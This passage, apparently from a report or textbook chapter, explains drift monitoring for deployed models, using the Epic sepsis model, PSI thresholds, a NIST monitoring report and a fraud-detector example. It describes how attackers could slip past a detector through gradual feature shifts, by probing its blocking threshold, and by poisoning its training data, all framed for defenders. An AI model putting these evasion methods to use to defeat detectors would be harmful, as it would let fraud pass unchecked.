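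Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) give a more definite account in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. One of them chaired the Michigan committee that switched the model off. They call the alerts spurious and say the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. This is concept drift, because a fever that once suggested sepsis might now be a sign of COVID-19. Their explanation is plausible, but the alert counts alone can't confirm it.

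A drift threshold can be misleading. The PSI for the rise in the share of patients with alerts is about 0.10, lower than for the move from card to phone payments. A hospital that waited for a PSI of 0.25 before acting would have done nothing, even though its nurses were already overwhelmed.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals adjust using data from their own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. Its AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, and it outperformed the original version in all four. But the score threshold for catching 60% of cases was 14 at one site and 37 at another, and at those thresholds only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Each hospital therefore needs its own baseline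 and threshold. In August 2025, more than 100 healthcare organisations were still using the original version.

### What monitoring teams lack

Monitoring software records a model's inputs and predictions, calculates measures such as the PSI and alerts engineers when a measure departs from what they expect. In *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems*, Naveed, Barnett and colleagues (2025) reviewed 136 publications, 36 of them from outside the academic literature. They found that methods for monitoring performance and drift were more mature than methods for monitoring fairness and other aspects of responsible AI. They also found few automated tools that companies could adapt to their own needs, and the publications often did not address the difficulties practitioners face.

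*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report published in March, describes some of those difficulties. It draws on three workshops that CAISI held in 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies, and on a review of 87 papers. Participants asked whether anyone had established baselines for performance, and said that companies needed thresholds to trigger a review. They lacked good sets of correct answers to compare a system's outputs with. They didn't know which monitoring tools to trust, and one asked about commercial products, "Has anyone assessed them?" The report is mainly about generative AI. Because it records what participants said, it can't show how common each problem is.

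A company can prevent some of these problems before release. The payments company could save a labelled reference sample, record the detector's error rate for each payment method and set aside money for investigators to label new cases. It could also test the monitoring software by blanking out device information in a copy of the data and checking whether the alarm sounds before the detector crosses its limit.

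Agents need other measures, because free text has no fixed categories to compare. The company could track the dispute assistant's average refund and how often staff reverse its decisions. The security assistant's owners could count how many of its searches find nothing. If a log field were renamed, that number would jump within hours, long before anyone discovered the intrusions the assistant had dismissed.

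Monitoring people's conversations with an agent also raises privacy problems. Rao and colleagues note that companies may avoid monitoring because of its cost. The EU's AI Act will eventually require monitoring for high-risk systems, but companies with other systems can still decide that it isn't worth the money.

### Is it drift or a slow attack?

A gradual change in thieves' tactics can look like ordinary drift. Suppose the company compares each month's payments only with the previous month's, and thieves move a feature from a 50/50 to a 70/30 split in ten equal monthly steps. The PSI for each month is only about 0.002, so the monitor raises no alert, although the PSI for the whole change is 0.17. The company should also compare new payments with a fixed reference sample. That comparison would detect ordinary slow drift too, so an alert wouldn't show whether thieves caused the change.

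Drift statistics can't establish intent, but investigators can look for other evidence:

- Concentration: a new payment method affects customers of many kinds, while an attack may come from a few linked accounts, devices or recipients.
- Position: payments that cluster just below the score at which the detector blocks them suggest that someone has been looking for the limit.
- Benefit: a software fault causes mistakes in both directions, while an attacker has no reason to cause mistakes that lose money for the attacker.
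- Timing: a change that starts on the day of a software update or a public holiday probably has an innocent cause.
- Response: if the company changes the detector's threshold and the suspicious payments move to just below the new one, somebody is adapting to it.

Each of these clues can mislead. A large gang can spread its payments over thousands of stolen accounts, and honest customers also adapt when they learn that a shop's card reader rejects payments above a certain amount. An attacker may also start on the day of a known update so that the effects of the attack are mistaken for faults the update caused. Several clues together are stronger evidence than one. A thief would probably find the response to a changed threshold the hardest to disguise without giving up the stolen money.

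The company should find out before it retrains the detector. If thieves have been making suspicious-looking payments and never disputing them, as in the earlier poisoning example, retraining on recent data would teach the detector to approve similar payments. Investigators should keep a copy of the old model and the suspicious data, and leave payments from the suspect accounts out of the training set until they know more.

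### What should happen after an alarm?

One participant in the NIST workshops said it was often unclear what the plan was once a monitor had found something. The payments company needs to decide in advance who can switch the detector off and what will replace it. Until it knows the cause, the company could send more payments to human reviewers or fall back on simple rules. It should also warn other teams that use the detector's scores.

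Switching a system off also removes whatever benefit it was providing. In Michigan, the loss was probably small. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* found that, of 2,552 patients with sepsis, the model identified only 183 whose doctors had not given antibiotics in time. A payments company that switched off its only fraud check could lose a large amount of money within hours.

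Investigators can then label a fresh random sample to confirm that performance has fallen, and look for what changed. Finlayson and colleagues offer a checklist for hospitals that groups the causes into changes in technology, in population and setting, and in behaviour. Examples include new scanners, software updates that alter the meaning of a variable, mergers that bring in different patients, and payment rules that change which diagnoses doctors record. They also want an easy way for doctors and nurses to report strange results. The payments company's customer service staff could make similar reports, since they hear about wrongly blocked payments first.

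The remedy depends on the cause, as in the examples of the renamed log field and the new definition of fraud. Engineers should correct any fault in the data before they retrain the model, because the model could otherwise learn the fault.

When several things have broken at once, counterfactual model testing can help decide which to fix first. In the twelve-week streaming example, Leest and colleagues introduced five faults. In week 6, a large share of customer profiles failed to load, but fixing this would hardly have improved the predictions. In week 9, correcting an error in the currency units was the most valuable repair. The method identified this repair but underestimated its benefit. When the researchers left out the change in customers, the same repair appeared to make the model slightly worse.

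A repair can also make a model perform worse. By week 12 the streaming service's activity data was badly out of date, yet restoring it lowered the F1 score, because the model then missed more of the customers who were about to leave. Engineers should test a repair on labelled cases before they release it and, if they can, run the repaired model alongside the old one for a while without using its predictions. Once the repaired model is in use, they need to record a new baseline, or the monitor will keep comparing it with the old model.
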